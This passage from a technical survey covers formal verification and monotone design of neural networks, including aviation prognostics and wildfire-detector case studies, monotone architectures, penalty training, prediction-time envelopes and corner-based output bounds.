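Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, developed a convolutional network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft. The network reads measurements taken over time, and its estimates help plan maintenance on the ground. In ForMuLA, a joint project that ended in 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used this network to test whether formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) could support certification.

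In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) wrote the stability and monotonicity requirements as linear constraints on inputs and outputs. Stability here means that small disturbances of the input do not change the estimate much. Verification researchers usually call this robustness, a term aviation engineers use differently. In the outline of certification practice in Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for.

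The requirements apply to the whole input domain, but Kirov and colleagues replaced them with local properties around the points of the test dataset, which makes each query small enough for existing tools. The proofs therefore cover only the neighbourhoods of the test points. They left the question of how closely the local properties approximate the original requirements to future work.

Kirov and colleagues combined an existing verifier with a two-step method that uses enclosures to prove properties and simulations to look for counterexamples. A query can remain undecided after both steps. They report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable. According to EASA's summary of ForMuLA, the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks. The summary gives no counts of proved, refuted or timed-out queries. Cofer lists α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou and VeriNet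 as candidate tools for this kind of assurance work more generally.

Other researchers can run the same kind of test, because Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, published the networks, the test data and the scripts that generate the properties. The material has been part of the annual verification competition since 2022. As Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, it contains three networks and three kinds of property:

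- robustness, with 2 to 16 inputs disturbed by 5% to 40%;
- monotonicity, with the upward shifts from a data point described earlier;
- "if-then" properties, which require the estimate to stay in an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges.

The "if-then" properties are reachability questions, so one benchmark covers all the main properties discussed here. The 2022 competition also included monotonicity queries for networks that help databases predict how many results a search will return.

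### Wildfire detection

The veriFIRE project, a collaboration between the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University, checks an airborne system that looks for wildfires in infrared images. One network picks out suspicious spots. A second network, the detector, takes a 25-by-25-pixel crop around each spot from two consecutive frames and returns a confidence score. The system raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) verify the detector, which has 92,481 parameters.

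A stronger fire signal should not lower the score. The change affects many pixels together, so Refaeli and colleagues place an extra linear layer in front of the detector. Its only input is the signal intensity s, and its output is the complete image,

L(s) = b + s·t,

where b is a recorded background without fire and t is the pattern of a simulated fire, which is zero in the earlier frame. The background becomes the layer's bias and the fire pattern becomes its weights. The combined network f(L(s)) has one input instead of 1,250, and any verifier that supports the detector's layers can process it.

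For each pair of background and fire pattern, they calculate the score at s = 1 as a baseline. They then use α,β-CROWN to check that the score never drops below this baseline as s rises from 1 to 2. Since the baseline is a known number, the check needs only one copy of the network.

They also verified a property involving blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its light over neighbouring pixels. The spread differs slightly between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances. The property requires the score to stay above the alert threshold for every permitted combination of the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the pixel, the amount of blur and the intensity. Verifiers don't support some operations in the manufacturer's blur function, so another network with 18,521 parameters approximates it.

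| | Intensity | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs per query | 1 | 4 |
| Proved | 1,134 | 548 |
| Refuted | 877 | 212 |
| Timed out | 0 | 1,251 |
| Average time per proof | 237 s | 8,014 s |
| Average time per counterexample | 212 s | 44 s |
| Hardware per query | one processor | one graphics processor |

The 2,011 intensity queries took 226 seconds each on average, and all finished within five minutes. Of the blur queries, 62% reached the four-hour limit. The paper gives the number of blur queries as 1,698 in its description of the experiment but 2,011 in its results, and the outcomes add up to 2,011. Its average of 2,188 seconds for all blur queries is misleading because it matches the published figures only if every timeout counts as zero seconds. Counting each timeout as four hours raises the average to about three hours.

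Both checks test whether a score stays above a threshold, but the intensity check covers a line segment in the space of images, while the blur check covers a four-dimensional set and requires analysing an additional network. These results therefore do not show that monotonicity is easier to prove than reachability. The blur proofs apply to an approximation of the blur function, not to the function itself. The approximation's error was below the sensor's noise on validation data, but nobody has proved a limit on it for all inputs.

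### Why a baseline comparison is weaker than monotonicity

Refaeli and colleagues define monotonicity over any two intensities, but their queries compare each intensity only with the baseline. A score could rise from s = 1 to s = 1.5, fall almost back to its starting value by s = 2, and still pass the check.

The example network behaves this way in x1. With x1 = 0 as the baseline,

f(x1, x2) − f(0, x2) = min(x1, 1 − x1),

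which is never negative. The network passes the check for every x2, although its output falls by 0.5 between x1 = 0.5 and x1 = 1. Suppose that x1 is the strength of a fire, x2 is 0.6 and the system raises an alert at an output of 1. The output is 0.6 at the baseline, 1.1 at medium strength and 0.6 at full strength. The system would report the medium fire and miss the strongest one.

The baseline check still guarantees that if the baseline score is above the alert threshold, every stronger signal in the tested range also triggers an alert. But if the detector misses a fire at the baseline, it may detect the fire at one intensity and miss it again at a higher one.

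A genuine counterexample also refutes full monotonicity, since the baseline is one of the intensities that the full definition compares, but a proof establishes only the weaker property. If all 877 counterexamples are genuine, at most 56% of the samples are fully monotone between s = 1 and s = 2.

The paper also does not report the size of the drops, which matters because a fall of a thousandth counts the same as one that suppresses an alert. As in the two-copy check, there is no margin at the starting point, so a tiny rounding difference could look like a violation.

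Checking the full property would take two copies of the detector with the same background and fire pattern. The only two inputs would be the intensities, s1 ≤ s2. Alternatively, a verifier could bound the derivative of f(L(s)) with respect to s. Refaeli and colleagues report no results for either method.

### What a partial result is worth

For the braking network, the most useful result may be the list of cells where the requirement fails. Vidot argues that a network with known faults can still be part of a certified aircraft if the surrounding system prevents or mitigates unsafe behaviour. For example, a monitor could switch to a conventional program whenever the network's input falls in one of the listed cells. Engineers could also agree in advance on a maximum share and refine the cells until the upper bound falls below it or the lower bound exceeds it.

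Such a monitor has to cover both brake states in a failing pair, because the violation shows that the two estimates are in the wrong order but not which one is wrong. The estimate for the better brakes may be too long, which is only inconvenient, or the estimate for the worse brakes may be too short, which is dangerous. On the ground, engineers could find out which by running the physical model that the network approximates.

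In the wildfire project, Refaeli and colleagues look for background textures and fire patterns that the counterexamples have in common, then add similar examples to the training data. They learn less about the detector from timeouts, which mainly lead to changes in the verification, such as narrower input ranges or different solver settings. The proofs, like other local ones, cover only the recorded backgrounds, not those of a new flight.

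### What the aviation authorities ask for

Developers of conventional avionics software trace each part of the code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests have run. Cofer explains that neither method helps with a neural network, because no single weight implements a requirement and a few tests can run all of the code without revealing unintended behaviour. Certification therefore needs other evidence that training has not introduced such behaviour.

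EASA's guidance for machine learning, which it publishes as a series of concept papers, calls the corresponding process learning assurance. According to Vidot, one of its objectives is to verify the trained model against its requirements. A developer who lists monotonicity as a requirement must therefore supply evidence for it, but the guidance does not prescribe a method. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, says that several areas need further research to find efficient and practicable ways to meet the objectives. ForMuLA identified formal methods as one way to meet some of the objectives but did not recommend particular tools.

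A proof of monotonicity was not a general requirement when Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) published *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, a later version of the braking study. They write that such a proof may become mandatory in future regulations.

An industry committee has been drafting AS6983, a standard that separates the trained model from the software that runs on the aircraft. In Cofer's 2023 outline, developers first have to show that the trained model generalises, is stable and is robust, and then that the implementation preserves these properties on the target hardware. A proof over real numbers could contribute to the first task, while the rounding problems described earlier arise in the second.

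Cofer expected the first neural networks in safety-critical use to have a few well-defined numerical inputs. Developers might rule out unintended behaviour in such networks by formal proof, conventional mathematics or extremely dense testing. The braking network, with 15 inputs, comes close to this description. The wildfire detector falls outside it because it reads images, which Cofer excluded.

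In the United States, Paul, Prince and colleagues proposed a different approach in a 2026 report for the Federal Aviation Administration. The approach builds on the "Overarching Properties", which require that the intended behaviour is right, that the system delivers it, and that anything else the system does is acceptable. The report applies these properties to a system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. It is sponsored research and does not set certification rules.

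## Networks made monotone by design or by repair

The checks described so far apply to networks that are already trained, and many of them end without an answer. Developers can avoid this by choosing, before training, an architecture that is monotone for any weights. They can also train an ordinary network until a proof succeeds, or correct a finished network's outputs while it is in use.

### Non-negative weights

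The simplest monotone design uses non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations such as ReLU or tanh, while the biases can have any sign. If a layer's weight matrix W has no negative entries, raising an entry of its input z cannot lower any entry of Wz + b, and applying a non-decreasing activation cannot change that. This holds for every layer, so raising an input to the network never lowers its output.

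To keep the weights non-negative, the training program can store unrestricted numbers and use their absolute values, squares or exponentials as weights. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) instead resets negative weights to zero after each training step. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses non-negative weights to learn barrier functions, each a network with one hidden layer of 20 tanh neurons.

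With ReLU, however, such a network can represent only convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between two of their points. ReLU is convex and non-decreasing, and both adding convex functions with non-negative weights and applying ReLU to the result give convex functions again. This excludes simple monotone functions such as

x2 + min(x1, 0.5),

which equals the example network up to x1 = 0.5 and then stays level instead of falling. For x2 = 0, its values at x1 = 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. A convex function's value in the middle is at most the average of its values at the two ends. If it is within 1/8 of the target at both ends, it is at most 0.375 in the middle, which is 1/8 too low. So every such network, whatever its size, is off by at least 1/8 somewhere. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give the same figure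 for the square root.

ReLU networks with non-negative weights also cannot closely approximate some convex monotone functions, such as max(x, y), the larger of two inputs. Raising an input to such a network can only turn ReLUs on, so it never lowers any slope. But at x = 0.6, raising y from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the slope of max(x, y) in x from 1 to 0. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average error of these networks for max(x, y) on the unit square stays above a fixed constant, however large the network. Hjort and Rezine's network x + ReLU(y − x) computes the function exactly with a single ReLU, but it needs a negative weight.

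### Designs that can represent any monotone function

Non-convex activations remove the limit. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that networks with step activations, which jump from 0 to 1, can approximate any continuous monotone function on a box using non-negative weights and three hidden layers. An earlier construction by Daniels and Velikova needed as many hidden layers as there are inputs. For five inputs, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an error of 0.1, the size formula for the three-layer construction gives about 39 million neurons. Some monotone functions need exponentially many neurons if the weights are non-negative, but only polynomially many if negative weights are allowed.

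Gradient descent cannot train step functions directly, so developers use sigmoid or tanh. These activations are almost flat for large inputs, which slows training. They also bound the network's output, so the network cannot continue a trend beyond the data.

Min-max networks, which Sill introduced in the 1990s, avoid bounded activations. They consist of groups of linear functions with non-negative weights. The network takes the maximum within each group and then the minimum across the groups. Neither operation can turn an increase into a decrease, and enough groups can approximate any continuous monotone function. The function above needs only two groups with one linear function each:

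x2 + min(x1, 0.5) = min(x1 + x2, x2 + 0.5).

For most inputs to a min-max network, a single linear function determines the output, so a training example adjusts only that function. Igel's smooth min-max network (2024) replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations, so every linear function contributes to the output. The network remains monotone because its slope is a weighted average of the linear functions' non-negative slopes. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) uses a different smoothing with an adjustable sharpness, and the smoothed network approaches the original as the sharpness grows.

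Smoothing makes it harder to find where the output reaches a given level L. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) gives a formula for this point in the original min-max network. If each linear function has the form a + w·u with w > 0, the point is found by taking the smallest (L − a)/w in each group, then the largest of these values. The smooth network has no such formula and needs a numerical search. The Max-Monotone Networks in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), which the next section covers, also end in a minimum over monotone branches.

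Lattice networks store output values at the points of a grid and interpolate between them. They are monotone in an input if the stored values never decrease from one grid point to the next as that input increases. The table of the example network in the first section is such a grid, with the rows 0, 0.5, 0 and 1, 1.5, 1. Changing the last entries of the rows to 0.5 and 1.5 makes it monotone and gives x2 + min(x1, 0.5) again. A grid with two values per input has 2^n points for n inputs, so deep lattice networks combine many small lattices.

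Runje and Shankaranarayana returned to non-negative weights in 2023 but mixed several activations within each layer. Some neurons use ReLU, some use its reflection −ReLU(−z) = min(0, z), which is concave, and some use a bounded activation. A single reflected ReLU is enough for the function that ReLU alone could not represent:

x2 + min(x1, 0.5) = x2 + 0.5 + min(0, x1 − 0.5).

The developer has to decide in advance how many neurons use each activation. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that the bounded activation is unnecessary. Three hidden layers that alternate between ReLU and its reflection are enough, because the two can be combined to form a step. The function ReLU(min(0, αz − 0.5) + 1) rises from 0 to 1 and becomes steeper as α grows.

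They also show that ReLU alone is enough if all weights are non-positive instead of non-negative. Each layer then reverses the order, and an even number of layers restores it. On the unit square, for instance,

x2 + min(x1, 0.5) = 1.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x1) − ReLU(1 − x2),

where every weight is 0 or −1. Their final design lets training choose the signs. A layer computes W⁺·ReLU(z) + W⁻·ReLU(−z) + b, where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Both products are non-decreasing in z, so the weights need no constraint at all.

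### Monotone in some inputs only

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises the networks of Runje and Shankaranarayana, in which the developer labels each input as increasing, decreasing or free. The labels affect only the first layer, where the weights on increasing inputs are non-negative, those on decreasing inputs are non-positive and those on free inputs are unrestricted. All later weights are non-negative.

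This also restricts how the network can process the free inputs in later layers. Kim and Lee's scalable monotonic network of 2024 restricts them less by dividing each hidden layer into three streams: one with positive weights, one without restrictions, and one that combines the two kinds of input. A monotone input must never pass through a weight that could be negative. The example network already meets this condition for x2, because its second ReLU, which has a negative output weight, does not take x2 as an input. *Data-Driven Cohesive Zone Modeling within the Generalized Standard Materials Framework* (2026) adapts the three-stream structure for a model of material damage that must increase with one input and can depend on another in any way.

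### Accuracy of the newest designs

*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) presents MKAN, the most recent design in this comparison. MKAN is based on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a separate curve for each connection. Each curve is a spline, which is increasing if its coefficients increase from one to the next. MKAN obtains each coefficient by adding an exponential, which is always positive, to the previous one, so the network is monotone for all parameter values. MonoKAN, a similar design from 2025, is monotone only for some parameter values, and training must repeatedly bring the parameters back to those values.

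The table combines results from Sartor et al. and Krasnov et al. on five public datasets. COMPAS contains criminal records, Loan Defaulter contains bank loans, and Heart Disease contains patient data. The task for these three is to classify each person or loan. The other two tasks are to predict the number of comments on a blog post and the fuel economy of a car. For the smooth min-max network, the table gives the result of the best variant on each dataset.

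| Design | COMPAS, accuracy | Loan Defaulter, accuracy | Heart Disease, accuracy | Blog Feedback, root mean squared error | Auto MPG, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 0.154 | 10.3 |
| Min-max | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 0.163 | 10.1 |
| Deep lattice | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% | 0.161 | 13.3 |
| Mixed activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 0.154 | 8.4 |
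| Three streams | 69.3% | 65.0% | 88% | 0.150 | 7.4 |
| Smooth min-max | 69.5% | 65.5% | 91% | 0.154 | 7.5 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 0.149 | 7.3 |
| MonoKAN | 69.0% | 65.3% | 89% | 0.155 | 6.2 |
| MKAN | 69.6% | 65.5% | 90% | 0.154 | 6.7 |

On COMPAS and Loan Defaulter, the newest designs are hardly better than the simplest one. The COMPAS test set has 1,235 people, so a lead of 0.3 percentage points is about four people. The differences are larger on the car data, but MKAN's error there varies by 4.2 between runs. Many of the figures also come from earlier papers, which may have tuned their networks differently.

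Krasnov and colleagues also tested how well the designs learn random polynomials that are monotone in all inputs. With six inputs, MKAN had a mean squared error of 0.05 and the smooth min-max network 0.02, while the same type of network without the monotonicity constraint had an error of 16,063. The constraint can therefore improve accuracy by preventing overfitting when the true relationship is monotone. Most real datasets are monotone in only some inputs, and the paper leaves to future work a version of MKAN that constrains each connection separately.

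### Training until the proof succeeds

Liu and colleagues, whose certificate for two-layer blocks appeared in the section on derivatives, let the weights have any sign. They add a penalty to the usual training loss,

loss + λ·R, where R is the average of max(0, −∂f/∂x_i)² over the domain, summed over the monotone inputs.

Each training step estimates R from 1,024 random points drawn from the whole domain, so the penalty also applies where there are no data. Training starts with λ = 1. After training, the solver tries to certify the network. If it fails, the program multiplies λ by ten and trains again.

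In this form the smallest derivative always ended up slightly below zero. To see why, suppose that the data follow the example network exactly and that training adjusts only the output weight of the second ReLU, written −a. The slope in x1 on the right half of the square is then 1 − 2a. The data pull a towards 1, and the penalty pulls it towards 0.5, where the network would equal x2 + min(x1, 0.5). The best compromise has a slope of −1/(1 + 12λ), which is −0.077 for λ = 1 and −0.008 for λ = 10. This slope is negative for every λ, so the certificate never succeeds.

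This can be fixed by requiring a slope of at least b, a small positive number, instead of zero. With b = 0.01, the slope in this example is already positive at λ = 10. The paper prints the modified penalty as max(b, −∂f/∂x_i)², which for positive b would allow slopes down to −b. This is probably a misprint for max(0, b − ∂f/∂x_i)².

| Dataset | Features (monotone) | Training examples | Liu and colleagues | Deep lattice network |
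|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 13 (4) | 4,937 | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| Blog Feedback | 276 (8) | 47,302 | error 0.158 | error 0.161 |
| Loan Defaulter | 28 (5) | 418,697 | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Chest X-ray | 4 and an image (2) | 4,484 | 66.3% | 65.4% |

The certified networks also had fewer parameters, for example 8,492 instead of 27,903 on Blog Feedback. But the X-ray result depends on training the part of the network that reads the image together with the rest, as Liu and colleagues did. The lattice network received fixed image features, and with fixed features Liu and colleagues' method reached only 62.3%. They did not include an unconstrained network in the comparison, so the results do not show how much requiring monotonicity lowers accuracy.

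Random points poorly cover a domain with hundreds of dimensions, so for Blog Feedback they added a layer that compresses the features that have no monotonicity requirement into ten. The loop is not guaranteed to end with an accurate network, because a very large λ can make the penalty outweigh the fit to the data.

### Training on counterexamples

COMET, a tool by Sivaraman and colleagues, uses a solver during training. For each training point, the solver changes only the monotone features and searches for the worst violations, which are the lower input with the highest output and the higher input with the lowest output. In a regression task, COMET then averages the outputs for the training point and both counterexamples, and uses that average as the new label for all three.

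For the point (0.8, 0) in the example network, where the output is 0.2, the solver would find (0.5, 0) with an output of 0.5 and (1, 0) with an output of 0. All three points would get the label 0.233, which flattens the fall between them. In classification, the counterexamples get the training point's label. COMET repeats the search for every batch of training data, so outdated counterexamples do not accumulate.

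On average, this removed 62% of the counterexamples on the test data. It also lowered the mean squared error on every regression task, for instance from 14.4 to 11.7 for Boston house prices when the predicted price had to fall as the crime rate rose. But it does not guarantee monotonicity, so COMET also corrects the network's predictions.

### Envelopes at prediction time

The upper envelope of f replaces the output at x with the largest output at x or any lower input, where "lower" means that no monotone feature is larger and all other features are the same. Raising x only adds inputs to the set over which the maximum is taken, so the maximum cannot fall, and the envelope is monotone for any f. The lower envelope takes the smallest output at x or any higher input.

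In the example network, the upper envelope in x1 is x2 + min(x1, 0.5). The lower envelope is x2, because raising x1 to 1 always brings the output down to x2. Both are monotone, but the upper envelope changes the output by 0.125 on average and the lower one by 0.25. COMET uses whichever envelope fits the training data better.

With several monotone features, the solver has to vary them together. For example, a network might compute ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), which decreases in both inputs, when its output should increase in both. Varying one input at a time would correct the output at (1, 0) to 1, because the search reaches (0, 0), but would leave it at 0 at (1, 1), because the network outputs 0 everywhere on both search paths. The corrected output would still fall from (1, 0) to (1, 1). A joint search also reaches (0, 0) from (1, 1), so it returns 1 at both points.

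The correction had little effect on accuracy. These are the results on test data:

| Task | Original network | Envelope only | COMET (training and envelope) | Min-max | Deep lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG, three features, error | 9.33 | 9.63 | 8.81 | 10.14 | 13.34 |
| Boston, crime rate, error | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.07 | 25.89 | 12.06 |
| Heart Disease, two features, accuracy | 85% | 85% | 86% | 75% | 86% |
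| Adult, working hours, accuracy | 84% | 84% | 84% | 73% | 85% |

The first three rows are averages over three random splits of the data. The car errors vary by about two to three between splits, so the differences in car error between COMET and the original network mean little.

Each prediction needs a solver call, which took a few seconds for small networks on the car data. Searching for the worst violation over all pairs of inputs took 48 minutes, because the solver had to search over both inputs instead of one. The time per prediction grows with the size of the network and, more slowly, with the number of monotone features. At three seconds each, a million predictions would take about 35 days on one machine. If the solver stops before proving that it has found the maximum, the guarantee no longer holds.

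An envelope can also spread errors. If a credit network gives an unjustifiably high score at a very low income, the upper envelope gives everyone with a higher income and the same other features at least that score. Every envelope value is an output that f produces somewhere in the domain, so limits proved for f over the whole domain also hold for the envelope. Limits proved for a smaller region may not. At x1 = 1, for instance, the example network never exceeds 1, but its upper envelope reaches 1.5.

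### Choosing a route

| Route | What is guaranteed | Extra cost in training | Extra cost per prediction | Keeps an existing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone design | monotone for all weights | little | little | no |
| Penalty and certificate | monotone once the certificate succeeds | repeated training and solver runs | none | only if it already passes |
| Training on counterexamples | nothing, but fewer violations | solver calls for every training point | none | no, it changes the weights |
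| Envelope | monotone if every solver call finishes | none | a solver call | yes |

In 2020, COMET and training followed by proof were usually at least as accurate as the monotone designs. Newer designs are more accurate than both. On COMPAS, one reaches 69.5% accuracy, against 68.8% for Liu and colleagues' method of training followed by proof. On the car data, the error is 7.3, against 8.8 for COMET. On these benchmarks, a developer starting from scratch has little reason to choose a method that needs a solver.

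This supports the argument that a good design makes verifying monotonicity unnecessary. The two-line proof covers networks of any size, while a verifier may need exponential time for each one. For ReLU networks with non-negative weights, the proof also holds under rounding if the order of additions is fixed. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so each rounded operation is still non-decreasing, and so is the deployed network. A certificate for a network whose positive and negative paths nearly cancel does not guarantee that the network stays monotone after rounding.

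But many networks arrive already trained, like the one for aircraft bearings in the previous section. A customer or regulator who receives one may have neither the training data nor the right to change the weights, and a retrained network would have to pass all its other tests again. The customer or regulator can only verify the network as it is or put an envelope around it.

The available designs may also not fit the requirement. In the wildfire detector, non-negative weights would make the score rise with the brightness of every pixel, including pixels of sunlit ground. That condition is much stronger than the one required and probably harmful. A monotone design also does not limit how high or low the output can go, so reachability questions still need a verifier.

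## Using monotonicity to bound outputs from two corners

Reachability questions are much easier to answer for a network known to be monotone, by proof or by design. Over a box of inputs, a monotone network has its smallest output where every input is lowest and its largest where every input is highest, so evaluating it at those two corners gives the exact output range. Weaker versions of this idea work for networks that are monotone in only some inputs, or in none.

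### Exact ranges for monotone networks

Let *low* be the corner of the box where every input is at its lower limit, and *high* the opposite corner. If f is monotone in all its inputs, then every x in the box satisfies

f(low) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(high).

The network's output reaches both bounds and, because the network is continuous, every value in between. If the output decreases as some input increases, that input's lower and upper ends are swapped between the two corners.

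Hjort and Rezine's network, x + ReLU(y − x), is monotone in both inputs. Its outputs at the two corners are 0 and 1, so monotonicity gives the range [0, 1]. Zonotopes, triangles and repeated halving of the inputs all failed to prove the upper limit of 1.

Computing an output range is NP-hard in general, but for a monotone network it takes two forward passes, whatever the network's size. An ordinary trained network must first be proved monotone, and deciding whether it is monotone is co-NP-complete. But one proof over the whole domain covers every box inside it, while a reachability verifier has to run again for each box. The corner bounds can also hold in floating-point arithmetic. A ReLU network with non-negative weights stays monotone under rounding if the order of additions is fixed, so the deployed program's outputs at the two corners bound everything it can return on that box.

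With several outputs, the corners give the range of each output but not how the outputs vary together. Suppose a network returns x1 and ReLU(2·x1 − 1), which both increase in x1. Their difference is min(x1, 1 − x1), which rises and then falls, and equals the example network's output at x2 = 0. Using the corners to check a specification that compares two scores, like those for ACAS Xu, therefore requires the difference of the scores to be monotone.

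### Fixing the monotone inputs

The example network is monotone in x2 but not in x1. Whatever x1 is, the output is largest at x2 = 1 and smallest at x2 = 0, so

largest output = max over x1 of 1 + min(x1, 1 − x1) = 1.5,

smallest output = min over x1 of min(x1, 1 − x1) = 0.

The question about a square is now two questions about a line segment, and a verifier needs only the first to prove an upper limit such as f < 1.6.

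The saving grows with the number of monotone inputs. For the 13 features of the COMPAS data, halving every input's range three times produces 8^13 boxes. If the network is monotone in the four features where monotonicity is required, the verifier can fix them and needs only 8^9 boxes for each limit, which is 4,096 times fewer. Fixing inputs also narrows the range of values that reach each ReLU, so more ReLUs are stable.

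### Mixed-monotone decompositions

A function that is not monotone can still have useful corners if we separate its rising and falling parts. A mixed-monotone decomposition of f is a function d(x, x') with three properties: d(x, x) = f(x), raising x never lowers d, and raising x' never raises it. For every x in the box,

f(x) = d(x, x) ≤ d(high, x) ≤ d(high, low).

The lower limit works the same way, so all outputs lie in [d(low, high), d(high, low)].

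The simplest decompositions come from writing f as a difference p − q of two monotone functions, with d(x, x') = p(x) − q(x'). The example network already has this form, with p = x1 + x2 and q = ReLU(2·x1 − 1). The corners give 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, which is the interval bound [−1, 2]. A better choice is

p = x2 + min(x1, 0.5), q = max(x1 − 0.5, 0).

The difference is the same function, but the enclosure shrinks to [−0.5, 1.5].

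A more general decomposition can give the true range here, although no difference of two monotone functions can, as the lower bound below shows. Let m(a, b) be the smallest value of min(t, 1 − t) for t between a and b if a ≤ b, and the largest value if a > b. Then d(x, x') = x2 + m(x1, x1') meets all three conditions and gives exactly [0, 1.5]. However, computing m requires solving the range problem for x1, so this decomposition saves no work.

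### Corners from derivative bounds

Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, obtains corner bounds for any network whose derivatives have known limits. Suppose the derivative in input j lies in an interval. If the centre of that interval is non-negative, the method treats the output as increasing in the input, and otherwise as decreasing. Let s_j be how far the interval extends to the wrong side of zero, w_j the width of the input's range, and a and b the corners where these directions suggest the smallest and largest outputs. Then

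f(a) − Σ s_j·w_j ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b) + Σ s_j·w_j.

This is again a difference of monotone functions. For an input x_j treated as increasing, f + s_j·x_j is increasing in x_j, and subtracting s_j·x_j restores f. If every derivative has a known sign, the added terms are zero and the bounds are exact.

In the example network, the derivative in x1 lies in [−1, 1], so s_1 = 1. The corner values are 0 and 1, and the resulting bound is [−1, 2], no better than the one from intervals. But after one split at x1 = 0.5, both derivatives have known signs on each half, and the corners give the exact range [0, 1.5] for each half. Changing the output weight on the second ReLU from −1 to −0.4 makes the network monotone, and the corners then give the exact range [0, 1.6] without a split, compared with [−0.4, 2] from intervals.

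Meyer's algorithm applies the formula to every run of consecutive layers in a deep network, L(L+1)/2 runs for L layers, and intersects the results at each layer. This gives tighter intervals than applying the formula once to the whole network, where the derivative bounds are wide, or separately to each layer, which ignores the shared inputs. The tighter intervals also narrow the derivative bounds of the next layer, which in turn tighten that layer's intervals.

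One test used three ReLU networks for handwritten digits, each with 256 neurons per hidden layer. The input sets were boxes of radius 0.03 around 250 images. The percentages show how often Meyer's bounds were at least as tight as those of another method.

| | 2 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers | 6 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against intervals | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Against ReluVal | 80% | 75% | 66% |
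| Against CROWN | 70% | 54% | 16% |
| Time per image, Meyer | 15 s | 36 s | 69 s |
| Time per image, CROWN | 0.8 s | 4.1 s | 10 s |

On 1,000 larger random ReLU networks, CROWN gave tighter bounds than the corner method in 99.9% of cases, so there is little reason to use the corner method for deep ReLU networks. Its main advantage in 2021 was that it accepted any activation with a bounded slope, including SiLU, which falls before it rises and which the other tools did not support. That advantage has shrunk because α,β-CROWN now handles arbitrary graphs of simple operations. Meyer also reimplemented the competing methods in Matlab. The Matlab version of CROWN failed on a sigmoid network for numerical reasons, which is weak evidence about the original tool.

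The ranking changes if the weights are uncertain. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) compares the corner method with an extension of the linear bounds used in the tool VeriNet. With uncertain weights, those bounds contain products of weights from different layers, and the number of products grows exponentially with depth. For two layers of 20 neurons, the corner method took 0.25 seconds and the linear bounds took 368 seconds, and the corner method's enclosure was about a quarter narrower. With a third layer, the linear bounds no longer fit into 16 GB of memory. The corner method could still process ten layers, but the width of its enclosure had grown from about 200 to 44 billion, too wide to prove anything useful.

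### Training a network to have tight corners

Fingerhut and colleagues build the decomposition into the network. They train two monotone subnetworks p and q, both with non-negative weights, and use f = p − q as the model. The enclosure on a box is

[p(low) − q(high), p(high) − q(low)],

which takes one pass through both subnetworks for each corner. Its width is the rise of p from low to high plus the rise of q, so training can reduce it directly:

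loss = (prediction error)² + β · (width on a small box around the training input).

This penalty can tighten the enclosure without changing the function. In the obvious split of the example network, p and q both contain max(x1 − 0.5, 0), which cancels in the difference but adds 0.5 to the rise of each. Removing it from both gives the better split and reduces the width from 3 to 2.

The width of the bound cannot be less than the total variation of f on the box. To calculate the total variation, take a chain of inputs in the box, each at least as large as the one before in every coordinate, and add up the sizes of the changes in f between neighbouring inputs. The total variation is the largest such sum over all chains. Each change in f is at most the rise of p plus the rise of q over that step, so the sum along any chain is at most the width. In the example network, raising x1 from 0 to 0.5,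 then to 1, and then x2 from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.5, −0.5 and 1. The total variation is therefore 2, so the width cannot fall below 2, although the true range is only 1.5 wide.

Fingerhut and colleagues also prove that some split always meets this bound. If v(x) is the total variation between the corner low and x, the best parts are

p = (v + f)/2 and q = (v − f)/2.

For the example network v = x1 + x2, and the formulas return the better split from above.

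The bound also implies that the method must give loose intervals for functions that change direction many times. The chain of twenty copies of 2·min(x1, 1 − x1) from earlier sections goes between 0 and 1 about a million times, so its total variation is about a million. Any interval computed by writing it as a difference of monotone functions is at least that wide, whereas the zonotope rule gives [0, 1]. Smaller boxes help, because a function usually changes direction less often on them. On each half of the example square, the better split gives the exact range.

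### Accuracy, tightness and speed

The main test function was sin x + 0.3·sin 3x + 0.05·x for x between −3 and 3. The tightness columns show the enclosure's width divided by the width of the sampled output range, for boxes of radius 0.05 and networks trained without the width penalty. The last two columns show how many times longer CROWN and α-CROWN took than the two corner passes.

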